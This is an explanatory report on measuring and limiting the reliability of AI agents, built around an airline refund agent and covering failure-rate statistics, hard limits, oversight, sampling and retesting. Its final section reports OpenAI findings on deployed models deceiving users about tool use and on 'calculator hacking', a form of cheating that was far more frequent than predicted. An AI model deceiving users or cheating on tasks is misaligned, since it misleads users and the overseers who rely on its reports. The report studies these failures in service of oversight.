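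According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a system that has run for some period without failing, and about which nothing else is known, has a 50:50 chance of failing within another period of the same length. After three days and 3,000 correct refunds, the airline should therefore put the chance of a wrong refund in the next three days at 50%.

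Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because the common faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix or a new sentence in an agent's prompt can also introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before the change no longer count in full.

Adding a second agent as a checker helps less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. If an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a checker misses 1% of errors, the product is one undetected error in 10,000 refunds. But the requests that confuse the first agent are often hard for the second as well. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in programs written by separate teams, and Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model often fail together.

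Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under the guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

The airline's payment system could refuse any refund larger than the original fare and any second refund on the same ticket. These limits work however often the model is wrong, as long as the agent can't change them. They don't stop every error, since the agent could still refund the full fare to someone entitled to half.

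### Higher standards for more freedom

Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use, with higher minimums for agents that act more autonomously. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful because a programmer reads its suggestions. The same success rate could be unacceptable in an agent that acts alone, especially if its failures are unpredictable.

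Many companies already limit their agents in this way. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarizes a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper* a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. They expect each additional nine to be about as hard to achieve as the one before. They acknowledge that a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they doubt that progress will be linear.

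The principle is sound, but the range is a judgment, not a calculation. An airline would do better to calculate its own threshold from the cost of its failures. By the earlier formula, unreviewed refunds need 99.8% and cancellations on full flights need 99.9%, while drafts need only 80%. A fixed threshold also encourages developers to optimize the score. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence, and say that passing should be necessary but not sufficient for release.

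### Six ways to rely on the model less

An agent that misses the standard may still be useful in a smaller role. Samani and Atkeson list six ways for a system to change how much it relies on a model. Here is how each could work for refunds:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Assignment: who does the work | Staff handle voucher tickets, and the agent handles the rest |
| Influence: how much the model's output counts | The agent's estimate is one of several inputs to a fraud score |
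| Invocation: when the system asks the model | Fixed rules settle simple refunds, and the agent sees only the others |
| Oversight: whether anyone checks the output | Staff approve every refund above $125 |
| Persistence: how long a decision stands | Staff can stop a refund before the nightly payment run |
| Latitude: what the model may choose | The payment system caps each refund at the fare |

Every option depends on something else being in place. For example, the airline can't hand voucher tickets to staff if it has dismissed the people who understood them.

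The direct evidence for adjusting reliance in this way is promising but limited. It comes mostly from laboratory optimization, robotics and puzzles, and none of it involves customer service. In one optimization study reviewed by Samani and Atkeson, the model's advice helped on some problems and hurt on others. Compared with always using the advice, a system that tested it against measurements did equally well on the problems where the advice helped and better on those where it hurt.

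The airline should still check a random sample of the work it no longer reviews, or it won't notice if that work gets worse.

The sample also needs the right weights. Suppose that in one month staff check all 3,000 large refunds and find 90 errors. They also check a random 5% of the 27,000 small refunds, or 1,350, and find 9 errors. Dividing 99 errors by 4,350 checks gives a failure rate of 2.3%. But each small refund in the sample represents 20, so the best estimate is 90 + (9 × 20) = 270 errors in 30,000 refunds, or 0.9%.

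### Why a result expires

A test result describes one version of a system doing one mix of work. Companies that host models often update them several times a year, and scaffolds can change even faster. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tracks the quality of one coding agent across 35 successive releases of its software.

The mix of work also changes, since a storm or a new fare type can fill the queue with requests that were rare during the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others because people use it differently.

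The airline should therefore retest after any change to the model, prompt, tools or refund policy, and at regular intervals in case something has changed without notice. If running 3,000 new tests each time is impractical, it can reasonably run a smaller test, return temporarily to closer review, and relax that review as the live sample grows.

Records from live use show whether the original estimate still holds. If the airline expects a failure rate of 1% and checks 500 random refunds, it should find about five wrong. At that rate, it would find twelve or more only about once in 200 such checks, so if it finds twelve, it should investigate.

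Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies also report and analyze incidents, as aviation does, and use the findings in later decisions. In Princeton University's response to the request for information, several of them also suggest labeling each incident by the kind of unreliability involved, such as inconsistency or misplaced confidence.

Incident reports alone don't give a failure rate. Passengers complain when a refund is too small but mostly not when it is too large, so overpayments are underreported. The number of incidents also has to be compared with the amount of work the agent did. Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions when self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode, and found that the companies ranked differently by total count than by events per mile. An airline should therefore record the agent's version and how many refunds it handled alongside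 every incident.

Each incident should become a new test task, kept separate from the random sample. The incident set shows whether old failures have returned. Mixing it into the random sample would make the agent look worse than it is in ordinary use.

### Do test results predict failures in use?

The most relevant published data come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT:

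1. They took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another model counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about tool use.
4. After the release, the team made the same counts in real conversations with the new model.

Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the predictions were, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, and any method that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

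The method was more useful for kinds of misbehavior whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only forbidden content. For forbidden content, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. This is good evidence for testing on a random sample of real work as well as on past failures.

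The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product, including its tools. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An airline that tests its agent on a simplified copy of its booking system could make similarly large errors.

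Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a given misbehavior often changed more from week to week under the same model than it did when a new model arrived. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but the variation is still another reason to keep measuring between releases.

These results concern single replies in a chat, and the main study excluded OpenAI's coding agent and business customers. They don't show whether an agent's success rate or pass^k on a benchmark predicts how often it will fail at a company's work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that today's overall scores don't predict this. It proposes ranking benchmarks by how well their results predict performance on new tasks, but does not test the proposal on real deployments. There seems to be no published study that compares the same agents' failure rates on benchmarks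 and in the workplace. A company can collect its own evidence by writing down, before release, the failure rate it expects and later comparing it with the rate in its random checks.
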